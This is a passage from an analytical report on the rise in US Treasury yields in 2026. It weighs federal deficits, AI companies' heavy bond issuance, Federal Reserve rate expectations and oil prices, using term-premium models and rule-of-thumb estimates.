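Several analysts thought the buybacks could make investors more nervous. Patterson, a former investor now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the Treasury had overridden its buyback schedule two weeks after publishing it. Lenders value a Treasury that borrows predictably, and a sudden change suggests officials are worried. Patrick O'Hare of the research firm Briefing.com said investors might regard the plan as a "shell game", in which the government moves its debt around without reducing it. Stanley Druckenmiller,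 a billionaire investor and Bessent's former mentor, objected that artificially low yields would let politicians put off dealing with the deficit.

Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the consulting firm RSM, worried instead that lower long-term yields could make it harder for the Fed to control inflation, according to Cox (2026), in *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market*. If investors agreed, they would want extra yield to cover the inflation, which would defeat the purpose of the buybacks.

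These concerns are reasonable, but there is little evidence that they moved yields much. The rise on 9 September may have had other causes, since oil passed $100 that day and investors may have wanted a larger buyback rather than been alarmed by the programme. In November the Treasury kept the $6 billion limit and left its bond auctions unchanged, according to *为削减长债标售铺路* by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026). Ashok Bhatia, the chief investment officer of the fund manager Neuberger Berman, welcomed the decision because some investors had expected the Treasury to cut sales of long-term bonds to force yields down.

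### Who is crowding out whom?

The investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma argues that the government, not the technology companies, has done the excess borrowing in this cycle, and that it is therefore crowding out AI rather than the reverse. In *Why America’s debt binge is starting to matter* (Sharma, 2026), he warns that long-term rates decisively above 5% could derail the AI boom.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument in a podcast, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* (Patterson and Mallaby). He calls the situation a textbook case of crowding out, and finds it odd that an administration that wants a rapid AI build-out complains about the companies' bonds. He adds that the biggest AI companies still owe little relative to their earnings.

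That is a good reason to worry more about the government's finances than about Microsoft's. But AI borrowing could still raise Treasury yields, because even a company with excellent finances can sell enough bonds to raise borrowing costs for everyone else. Mallaby accepts this, saying that company bonds must compete with Treasuries and that hyperscalers sold about ten times as many bonds in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

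Government borrowing and AI borrowing can crowd each other out at the same time. Suppose every extra $1 trillion of bonds raises yields by one percentage point. The government sells an extra $400 billion and AI companies sell an extra $300 billion, so yields rise by 0.7 points. The companies pay 0.4 points more because of the government, and the government pays 0.3 points more because of the companies.

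The disagreement is therefore mostly about whose borrowing is excessive. Someone who takes the AI build-out as given will blame the deficit, and vice versa. Sharma's version has another problem if Bessent is right that AI companies hardly care what they pay to borrow. Deficits would then make data centres more expensive but prevent few of them, and most of the displaced investment would be elsewhere in the economy.

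### Why 2026?

Those who stress AI borrowing respond to the fiscal explanation by pointing out that US deficits have been large for years. Patterson, who thinks both matter, says in the podcast that worries about US debt are not new, whereas technology companies began borrowing heavily only in the past year or so. A long-standing deficit can explain why yields are high, but it is less useful for explaining why they rose in one particular summer.

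The figures support this reply. The deficit was slightly larger in 2024, at 6.3% of GDP, than in 2026. In February 2026 the CBO was already forecasting a deficit of $1.9 trillion, or 5.8% of GDP, for the year, and the 10-year yield was about 4% late that month. The final deficit exceeded the forecast by only 0.4% of GDP, but by then the yield had risen by more than a percentage point.

Those who blame government debt can argue that the fiscal outlook worsened as yields rose. By August the CBO expected the deficit to exceed $2 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Will Top $2 Trillion This Year, CBO Says* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the government refunded $145 billion to importers during the fiscal year. The refunds are a one-time cost, but the lost tariff revenue could continue for years, which matters more to someone buying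 a 10-year note. In October, net customs revenue was 39% lower than a year earlier, and the $404 billion deficit was a record for the month. Even so, the yield was lower in late November than in September, so bad news about the deficit does not reliably push it up.

A better answer is that investors' tolerance for debt can change even when the deficit doesn't. As debt accumulates and central banks buy less, the Treasury has to find more buyers who care about the price, and a deficit that caused little trouble in 2024 may require a higher yield in 2026. Brusuelas wrote in August that debt becomes unsustainable when investors decide it is, and that this appeared to be happening. But a change in tolerance could explain a rise in yields at any time, and nobody can check that explanation without an independent measure of tolerance. Yardeni saw no sign that investors were punishing the government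 for its deficits. He expected the 10-year yield to stay between 4% and 5%, but it rose above 5% within days of Ma's article.

Yields also rose in Britain, France, Germany and Japan, where governments have heavy debts but technology companies are not borrowing on the American scale. This is evidence against AI borrowing being the sole cause. It is weaker evidence that deficits are to blame, because all four countries also faced higher oil prices, and investors who can earn more on American bonds will want higher yields elsewhere too.

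The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because yields did not rise during the first months of heavy bond sales. Neither government borrowing nor AI borrowing alone explains why yields began to rise after the war with Iran started.

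## The view that Federal Reserve policy, growth and oil prices are the main cause

At the start of 2026, investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. By September they expected increases, because the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices and the US economy had kept growing. In *Bond Yields*, a 10 September analysis for the Canadian bank TD, Rai (2026) attributes most of the rise in the 10-year yield to this change in expectations.

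### Two ways to split a yield

The 10-year yield equals the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, plus the term premium. One Fed rate increase has little effect on that average. If the Fed raises its rate by 0.25 percentage points and investors expect it to undo the increase after two years, the average rises by 0.25 × 2/10, or 0.05 percentage points. The average rises more only if investors expect a larger or longer-lasting increase.

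The yield also splits into a real yield and compensation for expected inflation. Traders call the second part the breakeven rate because ordinary and inflation-indexed notes earn the same if inflation matches it.

Separating a Treasury yield into expected short-term rates and the term premium requires a model. Economists mainly use three: the Adrian, Crump and Moench model, which the New York Fed publishes; the Kim and Wright model of the Federal Reserve Board; and the Christensen and Rudebusch model of the San Francisco Fed. Each model summarises the yields on Treasuries of different maturities in a few factors, estimates from past data how those factors tend to move, and uses them to forecast short-term rates. The term premium is the part of the yield that the forecast does not account for. The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* (2026) describes a three-factor model that its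 economists fit to daily yields since December 1987.

### PIMCO's analysis of June 2026

In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui of the bond fund manager PIMCO used the San Francisco model to examine how much AI borrowing contributed to the rise. He compared yields on 27 February, the last business day before the war, with those on 27 May. The 10-year yield rose by about 51 basis points over that period, with higher expected short-term rates accounting for 38 and the term premium for 13.

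A glut of long bonds should mainly raise the term premium. Karoui therefore concluded that the idea that AI borrowing had contributed to the rise "appears overstated". If the model is right, AI companies and the government together added at most about 13 basis points to the yield by selling long bonds, unless something else was pulling the term premium down.

Karoui also pointed out that the average duration of the main US bond indices was well below its post-pandemic peak, and argued that investors therefore had not yet had to absorb the full effect of AI borrowing. This argument is weaker, because the risk investors must hold also depends on how many bonds there are, and because duration falls automatically when yields rise.

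Karoui did see an effect in the corporate bond market. Hyperscalers had sold about $21 billion of 10-year dollar bonds by late May, 13% of the investment-grade total, and about $32 billion of 30-year bonds, more than 30% of the total. Spreads had widened on their longest bonds but not on those of most other companies. He thought AI borrowing might become a lasting influence on yields, but over several years.

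### Did the split change after June?

PIMCO's figures stop when the yield was about 4.5%, so they do not cover the climb above 5%. Later estimates for longer periods show a similar split. Rai found that the yield rose by 80 basis points between late February and early September, of which 50 came from expected short-term rates, 20 from the term premium and 10 from expected inflation. The term premium's contribution had hardly changed since mid-July.

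The San Francisco Fed's figures for 19 November give a 10-year yield of 5.04%, up from 4.17% a year earlier. Expected short-term rates rose by 66 basis points and the term premium by 20.

| Estimate | Period | Rise in 10-year yield | Expected short-term rates | Term premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karoui | 27 February to 27 May 2026 | 51 basis points | 38 | 13 |
| Rai | Late February to early September 2026 | 80 basis points | 50 (plus 10 for expected inflation) | 20 |
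| San Francisco Fed | 20 November 2025 to 19 November 2026 | 87 basis points | 66 | 20 |

The term premium accounts for about a quarter of the rise in each case. However, the first and third estimates use the same model, so they are not independent.

*Lawler* (McBride, 2026) presents the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three Federal Reserve models over the period from the end of 2025 to 16 October. The New York and San Francisco models attribute almost all of the rise in the yield to expected short-term rates, but the Board's model attributes slightly less than half of it to the term premium. The yield had risen by about 0.9 percentage points, so the term premium would account for roughly 0.4 points, enough to leave room for a sizeable effect from bond sales.

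In the San Francisco figures, the expected short-term rate for the next two years rose by 1.06 percentage points over the year to November, which adds only 0.21 points to a ten-year average. For that average to rise by 0.66 points, expected rates for the following eight years must have risen by about 0.56 points on average. But Rai says that long-run expectations had changed little by September, and that futures contracts on the Fed's rate already implied some reversal by the end of 2027. If Rai is right, the model may be counting some of the term premium as expected rates, and PIMCO's figure of 13 basis points could be too low.

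Dallas Fed economists have a more basic objection to these models. Most of the models treat the term premium as payment for interest-rate risk, but the economists argue that investors also want to be paid for tying up money for a long time, even in floating-rate bonds. AI companies also tie up investors' money. A model that doesn't estimate this payment separately could attribute it to the wrong part of the yield.

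The changes in Treasury yields during September provide some evidence that does not depend on a model. An excess of long-term bonds should have raised long yields the most, but the 30-year yield rose less than the two-year and 10-year yields. Closing yields in *Model Portfolios* (Brinker, 2026) show that between 31 August and 30 September the two-year yield rose from 4.34% to 4.88% and the 10-year yield from 4.75% to 5.29%, an increase of 54 basis points each, while the 30-year yield rose by 39 basis points. Chinn saw the gap between short and long yields widening on 28 September, but the gap between two-year and 10-year yields did not change over the whole month.

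This supports the view that expected Fed rate increases were the main cause of the September rise. The Treasury's increased buybacks may have held down the 30-year yield, but they were still small.

### The Fed's increase

The Fed left its policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75% in July, although three officials voted for an increase. At Jackson Hole in late August, Warsh dismissed several months of softer inflation as unconvincing and said the Fed had "work to do" unless underlying inflation was falling clearly and fast enough. Investors put the chance of a September increase at 31% earlier that week and at about 70% after the speech, according to LPL Financial (2026).

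On 16 September, the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Most investors had expected the increase, so prices already reflected much of its effect. The 10-year yield had passed 5% during trading two days earlier. Expectations of further increases mattered more. By the end of the month, the two-year yield was almost a percentage point above the top of the new range. PIMCO forecast one or two more quarter-point increases by early 2027, according to summaries on Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers.

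### Oil and growth

The war kept fuel expensive. Traders worried about supplies through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and prices jumped again when a ceasefire collapsed over the summer. Baig (2026) wrote in *The Cure for Higher Yields May Be Higher Yields* that oil appeared to trigger a rise in yields across the G7 in the first week of September, when Japan's 10-year yield reached 3% for the first time since 1996.

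US gasoline prices rose by 9.1% in September and accounted for over half of that month's 0.6% rise in consumer prices, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Falls Nine Basis Points to 5.10%* (2026).

An oil shock adds little to average inflation over ten years if it passes quickly. Consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, or 2.6% higher excluding food and energy. If energy raised inflation by 1.1 percentage points for one year and then stopped affecting it, the ten-year average would rise by only 0.11 points. Rai points out that oil affects the 10-year yield more if the Fed responds by keeping interest rates high, and adds that volatile inflation also widens the term premium.

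Canada is a rough comparison, since it faced the same rise in world oil prices but had smaller government deficits. Its 10-year yield rose by about 60 basis points between late February and early September, compared with 80 in the US. This suggests that much of the American rise came from causes the two countries shared. But Canadian yields tend to follow American ones, so some of Canada's rise could have been caused by events in the US, including AI borrowing.

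Factors other than inflation also moved yields. The 10-year yield fell from 5.31% on 5 October to 5.09% on 16 October even as annual inflation rose, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026). RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) reported on 21 October that the term premium had eased over the previous week because investors were selling technology shares and buying bonds.

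The economy was strong enough for the Fed to raise rates. In May, a column republished as Bloomberg's *Ignore This Bond Market Slump At Your Own Peril* (2026) attributed most of the rise in yields to the business cycle, and first of all to stronger growth than investors had expected. Consumers had kept spending despite tariffs and expensive energy. In September, statisticians revised second-quarter growth up from an annual rate of 1.5% to 2.2%.

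Other data were weaker. Employers added 162,000 jobs in August, but the three-month average was only 71,000. At the end of September, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.7%, and the New York Fed's was 2.3%. Unemployment was low, at 4.1%, and there was little sign that higher rates were about to cause a recession. This explains why the Fed felt able to act on inflation, but it does not by itself explain why investors would expect higher rates for a decade.

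### What rising real yields show

In August, El-Erian and PIMCO drew attention to rising real yields. The 10-year yield rose 54 basis points in September, and by Brinker's figures the real yield accounted for 49 of them.

Jonathan Hill, who follows inflation markets at Barclays, said in the June Reuters analysis that he thought this pattern fitted an AI boom, because AI investment raises demand for capital now and may later lower inflation by making the economy more productive.

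The real yield includes expected short-term rates after inflation as well as part of the term premium, so the pattern does not show that bond sales were the cause. If investors came to expect the Fed's rate to average 4% over the next decade instead of 3.5%, and still expected inflation of 2.3%, the real yield would rise by half a point without any extra bond sales.

An oil shock can raise real yields while leaving breakeven rates flat if investors trust the Fed to raise rates enough to bring inflation back down. The small change in breakeven rates is therefore evidence that investors don't fear lasting inflation, but only weak evidence that oil wasn't the original cause of the rise in yields.

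### From AI investment to interest rates

AI may be one reason investors expect higher Fed rates. The neutral rate is the short-term interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If companies want to invest more and households do not save more, the neutral rate rises, and the Fed has to set a higher policy rate to keep inflation stable.

This applies even when a hyperscaler pays for its data centre in cash. Rising technology share prices can have a similar effect by making shareholders feel richer and spend more.

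Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cites two studies that expect AI to raise the neutral rate, the real interest rate at which saving and investment balance. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, argued that a successful AI boom would raise desired investment relative to saving, and Barclays reached a similar conclusion. PIMCO also came to accept this possibility. In September, PIMCO's Karoui wrote that AI spending might be raising the neutral rate, but he found little evidence that AI bonds were crowding out Treasuries, according to TMTPost's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*.

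If so, some of the 38 basis points in PIMCO's June analysis could be due to AI, since expected Fed rates include the Fed's likely response to AI-driven growth. Some could also be due to the federal deficit, which adds to spending too. The models separate expected rates from the term premium but do not show why either one changed.

If AI companies sold shorter-term bonds, as Bessent has suggested, investors would have to hold less interest-rate risk, but this would do little about the higher demand for workers, chips and electricity.

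Lawler noted that expected real rates began to rise at about the time actual and expected AI borrowing surged. But companies borrow more when they invest more, so this timing cannot separate the effect of the bonds from that of the spending. The war also began early in the period he examined.

Some evidence from PIMCO itself counts against the growth explanation. A July essay on Advisor Perspectives (2026) examined how the real interest rate that markets imply for the five years starting five years ahead moved on 43 days since January 2023 when leading AI companies released important new models. This rate should depend little on the current business cycle. It rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period, but it fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the release days and rose by 200 on all the other days.

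The essay suggests that AI news makes people worry about their jobs, so they save more and buy safe assets. Investors may also expect faster growth to improve the government's finances. Falling term premiums accounted for about half of the decline in long-term yields around the releases.

The result is evidence against the claim that investors raise their interest-rate forecasts whenever AI looks more promising. It is less relevant to the data-centre boom, because prices on the day a model is released respond to how good the model is compared with what investors expected, while companies usually announce spending plans on other days, often with their earnings. Even if AI lowers long-term rates by making workers anxious, it could also have raised rates in 2026 by causing a shortage of electricians.

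## Is AI borrowing large enough to move Treasury yields?

The debt AI companies sold in 2026 was large enough to add roughly 4 to 20 basis points to the 10-year Treasury yield, according to two common rules of thumb. The range is wide because analysts disagree about which debts to count and because neither rule was made for this kind of borrower. The yield rose by more than 100 basis points between late February and the end of September.

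### How much AI companies borrowed

The narrowest total covers only the five hyperscalers' dollar bonds. They sold $121 billion in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. In the first three quarters of 2026 they sold about $160 billion, according to an analysis by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East Asian economies (*AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, Newsroom America, 2026).

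The hyperscalers also borrow in other currencies. According to Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), Amazon sold $63 billion of dollar bonds and about $36 billion in foreign currencies, Alphabet sold $45 billion and about $35 billion, and Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each, all in dollars. Together they sold $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. The brokerage Tianfeng Securities reached the same total, $229 billion, for the period to 8 October, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026), so Brill's figures were probably several weeks old when he wrote on 30 November. Other estimates from late November go up to $296 billion.

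Bonds that AI companies sell in foreign currencies put less direct pressure on Treasuries than dollar bonds do, because many buyers of a Swiss franc bond, for example, would never have bought a Treasury. Alphabet has borrowed in euros, Canadian dollars, Swiss francs, sterling and yen, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026).

Wider totals add chip makers, data-centre developers and the special-purpose vehicles that own individual projects. Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by the end of May, four times as much as a year earlier, and forecast nearly $570 billion for the year, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top 500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says*. By 29 November the total was $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). June was the busiest month,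 with $115 billion, followed by November, with $80 billion. If the two counts use the same definition, borrowing passed the full-year forecast at least a month before the year ended.

The Federal Reserve's figure for "advanced computing" debt is higher, at over $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed includes some private securities sold to large institutions but leaves out other private placements. The $599 billion is therefore not simply a part of the $680 billion.

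| What the total covers | 2026 so far | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, dollar bonds | about $160 billion (to September) | $121 billion in 2025 | Newsroom America |
| Five hyperscalers, all currencies | $229 billion (to 8 October) | never above $50 billion a year in 2018–24 | 金融界 |
| AI-related debt worldwide | $599 billion (to 29 November) | $226 billion in 2025 | 金融界 |
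| "Advanced computing" debt | over $680 billion (to October) | $130 billion in 2023 | EconoTimes |

These sums are small compared with the whole market for investment-grade corporate bonds. By mid-August, US sales of such bonds had reached about $1.49 trillion, 37% more than a year earlier, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers*. Bank of America expected a record $2.1 trillion for the year. Sales of all US corporate bonds reached $1.9 trillion by the end of August, up 29.8%, according to the latest monthly figure, cited by Brill.

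Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI-led economic boom driving yields higher in US* puts investment-grade bond sales at $1.7 trillion over the 12 months to July. Yardeni's August note gave the same total for only seven months, which is implausible. It was probably the 12-month figure.

Technology and AI companies accounted for about 19% of investment-grade bond sales by mid-August, but 38% of sales of bonds longer than ten years. Longer bonds carry more interest-rate risk, so these companies' share of that risk was well above 19%.

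### Three ways AI debt adds interest-rate risk

*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February 2026 paper by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls), explains how this risk reaches the Treasury market. It measures the risk in 10-year equivalents, the amount of 10-year Treasury notes that would carry the same interest-rate risk. When yields rise slightly, a 30-year company bond with a 5.5% coupon loses nearly twice as much of its value as a 10-year note. So $10 billion of these bonds counts as about $19 billion of 10-year equivalents, while $10 billion of five-year bonds counts as only about $5.5 billion.

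The most visible source of risk is the sale of long-term bonds. Data centres last for many years and their income does not vary with interest rates, so their owners prefer long-term fixed-rate debt. Wall Street forecasts for AI companies' investment-grade bond sales in 2026 centred on $300 billion. The economists calculated that these sales could add as much as $360 billion in 10-year equivalents, about an eighth of what the Treasury's sales would add.

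AMRO's figures broadly support that conversion. The hyperscalers' dollar bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years, which fits a ratio of around 1.2 if the companies sold a mix of short and very long bonds.

Private loans add risk through the swaps that turn their floating rates into fixed ones. Suppose a data-centre developer borrows $1 billion for ten years at the short-term market rate plus 3%. It then agrees to pay a bank 4.5% a year on $1 billion in exchange for the short-term rate. The two short-term payments cancel out, so the developer pays a fixed 7.5% a year.

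The bank is in a similar position to an investor who has borrowed short-term money to buy a 10-year bond. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bank loses about $76 million on the swap and the developer gains the same amount. Most banks do not want to keep this risk. They can offset it by selling Treasuries or by signing an opposite swap with an investor. Either way, somebody else has to take on the interest-rate risk of about $1 billion of 10-year notes, even though nobody has issued a long-term bond.

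De Vere and colleagues thought such swaps might have added $50 billion or more in 10-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on what market participants told them. In June, Ramaswamy told Reuters that the quarterly figure was probably higher by then. Reuters compared it with the $540 billion of 10-year notes that the Treasury had sold in a year. But the Treasury also sells many other maturities. If $360 billion is an eighth of its annual supply, the total is about $2.9 trillion, and swaps at $50 billion a quarter would equal about 7% of it.

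The last channel works through banks, which usually use swaps to offset the interest-rate risk that their bonds add to the market. If Meta sells $10 billion of long-term bonds and banks sell $10 billion less as a result, the total amount of bonds stays the same, but investors have to hold more interest-rate risk. Financial companies accounted for about 38% of investment-grade bond sales in 2025, so the effect could be considerable.

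De Vere and colleagues only call this displacement conceivable, and judging by the sales figures, there seems to have been little of it overall. Investment-grade sales rose by about $400 billion in the year to mid-August, while technology and AI companies sold about $280 billion in total, so other borrowers must have sold at least $120 billion more than a year earlier. Banks might still have cut back while, say, drug makers borrowed more.

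The paper also looks for signs of the new risk in market prices. Extra long-term risk should raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields, whoever creates it, but the effect on the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates should depend on its source. When the government sells more bonds, Treasury yields should rise relative to swap rates. When AI companies pay fixed rates on swaps, swap rates should rise relative to Treasury yields.

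The economists tested this with three estimates of the 10-year term premium. The gap between 10-year and 30-year yields had become more sensitive to all three. The gap between 30-year Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to two of them and slightly more sensitive to the third. AI swaps would cause roughly this pattern. But bank regulation also moves Treasury yields relative to swap rates, and AI companies had been borrowing heavily for only a few months when the paper came out. The test is therefore better evidence that the swaps exist than that they are large.

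### An eighth, a quarter or two-thirds

Later estimates of AI debt relative to Treasury borrowing vary widely. Ramaswamy told Reuters in June that AI companies were supplying roughly 15% as much duration as the Treasury, which he called "a huge number". *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher* (Mark, 2026) reports an August estimate by the Japanese bank Nomura that technology companies' borrowing equalled 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times the previous year's figure. Mark takes the estimate from a social media post of 17 August. Neither Mark nor the post explains whether Nomura adjusted for duration or which Treasuries it counted, so the 25% is hard to use.

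The highest estimate comes from Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Cembalest counted about $320 billion of debt from the five hyperscalers, the chip maker Nvidia, and vehicles whose leases these companies guarantee. He put the long-term part at $303 billion in 10-year equivalents.

| Estimate | AI debt | Treasury debt it is compared with | Share |
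|---|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues, February | up to $360 billion in 10-year equivalents | duration of all Treasury sales | about 12.5% |
| Ramaswamy, in a Reuters analysis, June | AI-related issuance | duration of all Treasury sales | about 15% |
| AMRO, in Newsroom America, November | $160 billion at face value | $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year securities | about 20% |
| Nomura, in Mark, August | technology companies' borrowing | Treasury bond issuance | 25% |
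| Cembalest, in Tiarsmith, September | $303 billion in 10-year equivalents | "new long-duration Treasury borrowing" | about 68% |

The Dallas Fed and JPMorgan figures for AI debt are close, so nearly all the difference between an eighth and two-thirds comes from their figures for Treasury borrowing. The Dallas Fed estimate uses $2.9 trillion, while Cembalest's percentage implies only about $450 billion. He probably counted either net borrowing, which subtracts the debt that the Treasury repaid, or only its longest bonds.

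Goldman Sachs also counted roughly $300 billion of AI debt. This supports Cembalest's figure for the amount of debt but not the 68%, though Tiarsmith argues that it makes Cembalest's finding more credible.

There is a good case for using net figures, because Treasuries lose duration as they approach maturity and much of what the Treasury sells only replaces that lost interest-rate risk. Hyperscalers have few old bonds to replace. Tiarsmith points out that banks regularly repay investors, who can then buy the banks' new bonds, while buyers of hyperscalers' bonds mostly have to find the money elsewhere. AI companies' share of the growth in interest-rate risk is therefore larger than their share of gross sales.

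In February, the asset manager L&G (2026) made a similar comparison using US bonds other than Treasuries. The market for these bonds had grown by about $1.5 trillion a year over the previous decade. L&G expected AI to add $500–800 billion to that growth in 2026, or 30% to 50%, which would have been the largest yearly increase in at least ten years.

### Half of the increase, but a small part of the total

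On 24 September, the Financial Times' Alphaville blog compared the duration sold so far in 2026 with that sold in the same period of 2025. Hyperscalers accounted for about half of the increase in gross supply, according to ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS. Alphaville also found that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market and concluded that AI borrowing was not the main reason for higher yields.

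These findings are compatible because one compares this year's sales with last year's, while the other looks at how much the two markets grew. An invented example in 10-year equivalents shows how hyperscalers can dominate the increase and still supply little of the total:

| Seller | Last year | This year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | $2,800 billion | $2,950 billion | $150 billion |
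| Hyperscalers | $50 billion | $250 billion | $200 billion |
| Other companies | $1,000 billion | $1,050 billion | $50 billion |
| Total | $3,850 billion | $4,250 billion | $400 billion |

Hyperscalers account for half of the increase here but only 6% of this year's total. Each market's growth also depends on repayments. Bank of America expected investment-grade companies to borrow $750 billion more than they repaid in 2026. The federal government had to finance a deficit of $1.99 trillion, so its debt was growing more than twice as fast in dollar terms.

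There is some reason to prefer the first comparison when explaining why yields rose in 2026, because something must have changed to cause the rise. Large deficits were not new, but National Mortgage News reported in August that AI borrowing was "blowing past Wall Street's forecasts".

But the overall increase is small, so half of it is small too. TheStreet Pro's *A weird but useful way to think about the surge* (2026) weights new corporate bonds by how much their prices move when yields change. On this measure, companies were on course to sell about 23% more interest-rate risk in 2026 than in 2025. The hyperscalers' borrowing grew much faster, but from a low base. Investors also have to hold existing debt, and even $599 billion is less than 2% of the Treasury market.

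In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Robin Brooks uses a different measure to argue that AI borrowing is too small to move Treasury yields. He looks at corporate dissaving, the amount by which companies as a group spend more than they bring in. It is far below its level during the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while the government's dissaving is large by historical standards.

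This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies are using up the world's savings. It is much weaker evidence that their borrowing adds little to the interest-rate risk investors must hold, because one company's spending is another's income. If Amazon sells a 30-year bond and spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's profit offsets much of Amazon's deficit in the combined figures for all companies. But Nvidia may then put the money in a bank account or short-term securities, which carry hardly any interest-rate risk, while investors still have to hold Amazon's 30-year bond.

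### An estimate in basis points

The Congressional Budget Office assumes that interest rates rise by about 2 basis points for each percentage-point increase in the ratio of federal debt to GDP. A deficit of $1.99 trillion was about 6.2% of GDP, so US GDP is about $32 trillion. The $599 billion of AI debt is about 1.9% of that. If company debt had the same effect as federal debt, the AI debt would add just under 4 basis points to the 10-year yield.

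Research on the Fed's bond purchases implies a larger effect. When the Fed buys bonds, private investors have fewer to hold and yields fall, so yields should rise when companies sell more bonds. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, summarised the research as showing that purchases of $600 billion lowered the 10-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points. Those purchases equalled about 4% of GDP at the time, so buying bonds worth 1% of GDP lowered the yield by roughly 4 to 6 basis points.

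| AI debt in 2026 | Share of GDP | CBO rule | Bond-purchase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 billion (hyperscalers' dollar bonds) | 0.5% | 1 basis point | 2–3 basis points |
| $373 billion (increase in worldwide AI debt over all of 2025) | 1.2% | 2 basis points | 4–7 basis points |
| $599 billion (worldwide AI debt) | 1.9% | 4 basis points | 7–12 basis points |
| $680 billion (the Fed's measure) | 2.1% | 4 basis points | 8–13 basis points |

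The estimates based on bond purchases should perhaps be higher, because AI bonds are unusually long. The securities in the Fed's $600 billion programme of 2010–11 had an average duration of five to six years. The Dallas Fed's conversion implies a duration of more than nine years for AI bonds, or about 1.7 times as much interest-rate risk per dollar. With that adjustment, the $599 billion would add 12 to 20 basis points. This estimate is generous because the total includes debt sold after September, foreign-currency bonds, and loans that may be much shorter.

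The CBO's rule describes a long-run effect, much of which comes from federal debt displacing private investment, which makes capital scarcer and raises its return. AI companies borrow to build more capital, so their borrowing could affect yields quite differently. The rule also doesn't account for the maturity of the debt or how quickly investors have to absorb it.

The bond-purchase rule accounts for speed, but the Fed made many of the purchases behind it when markets were under stress and short-term rates were near zero. Its announcements also persuaded investors that rates would stay low, so some of the measured effect was unrelated to the supply of bonds. Oracle's bonds are a poorer substitute for the Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds that the Fed bought, so selling them should have a smaller effect than the rule implies. But Treasury buyers may care more about price now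 than they did then, which would make the effect larger.

Both rules also leave out the effect of AI spending on growth and the Fed's policy rate.

### Higher estimates, and borrowing still to come

In August, Bank of America estimated a much larger effect of 30 basis points on the 10-year yield during 2026. The social media post that Mark quotes attributes all of this to AI, but Mark also says the estimate covers the whole surge in corporate debt, "including AI borrowing". If technology and AI companies accounted for at most $280 billion of the $400 billion increase in investment-grade sales, their share of the effect would be no more than about 21 basis points. That is close to the top of the range from the bond-purchase rule.

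The Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). ING thought most of that fifth came from growth expectations rather than debt. If yields rose by about 100 basis points, AI borrowing would account for less than 10 of them. Karoui's figure for the whole increase in the term premium by late May is similar, at 13 basis points, but it doesn't cover AI companies' busiest month of borrowing.

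All of these estimates could be too low if investors had also begun to price in later borrowing, since buyers who expect heavy issuance of 30-year bonds in 2027 have a reason to demand a higher yield today. De Vere and colleagues cite estimates of $3–5 trillion for data-centre investment over the next three to five years. If companies borrowed half of that, the debt would equal 5–8% of current GDP. The CBO's rule would then imply a yield increase of about 9 to 16 basis points, and the bond-purchase rule about 18 to 49 before any adjustment for duration.

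An effect at the top of that range would account for a substantial part of the rise in the yield. But the effect would be that large only if investors had learned about nearly all of this borrowing during 2026, and the Dallas Fed economists were already quoting the investment estimates in February, when the yield was close to 4%. The borrowing may also be temporary. A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by Tiarsmith expected the hyperscalers and chip makers to sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027. Brill expects the hyperscalers to spend about $200 billion more than they bring in that year, but thinks their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028.

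## Do Treasury yields respond to AI borrowing?

An effect of 4 to 20 basis points is hard to see in a yield that sometimes moves by 13 in a day. Prices can still help to separate the explanations, because AI borrowing, government debt and Federal Reserve policy should affect spreads, demand at auctions and foreign bond markets differently.

If investors are replacing Treasuries with hyperscalers' bonds, as Yardeni suggested, Treasury yields should rise while spreads on those bonds stay narrow. If AI borrowing instead raises Treasury yields by adding to the amount of long-term interest-rate risk in the market, yields can rise whether or not spreads widen.

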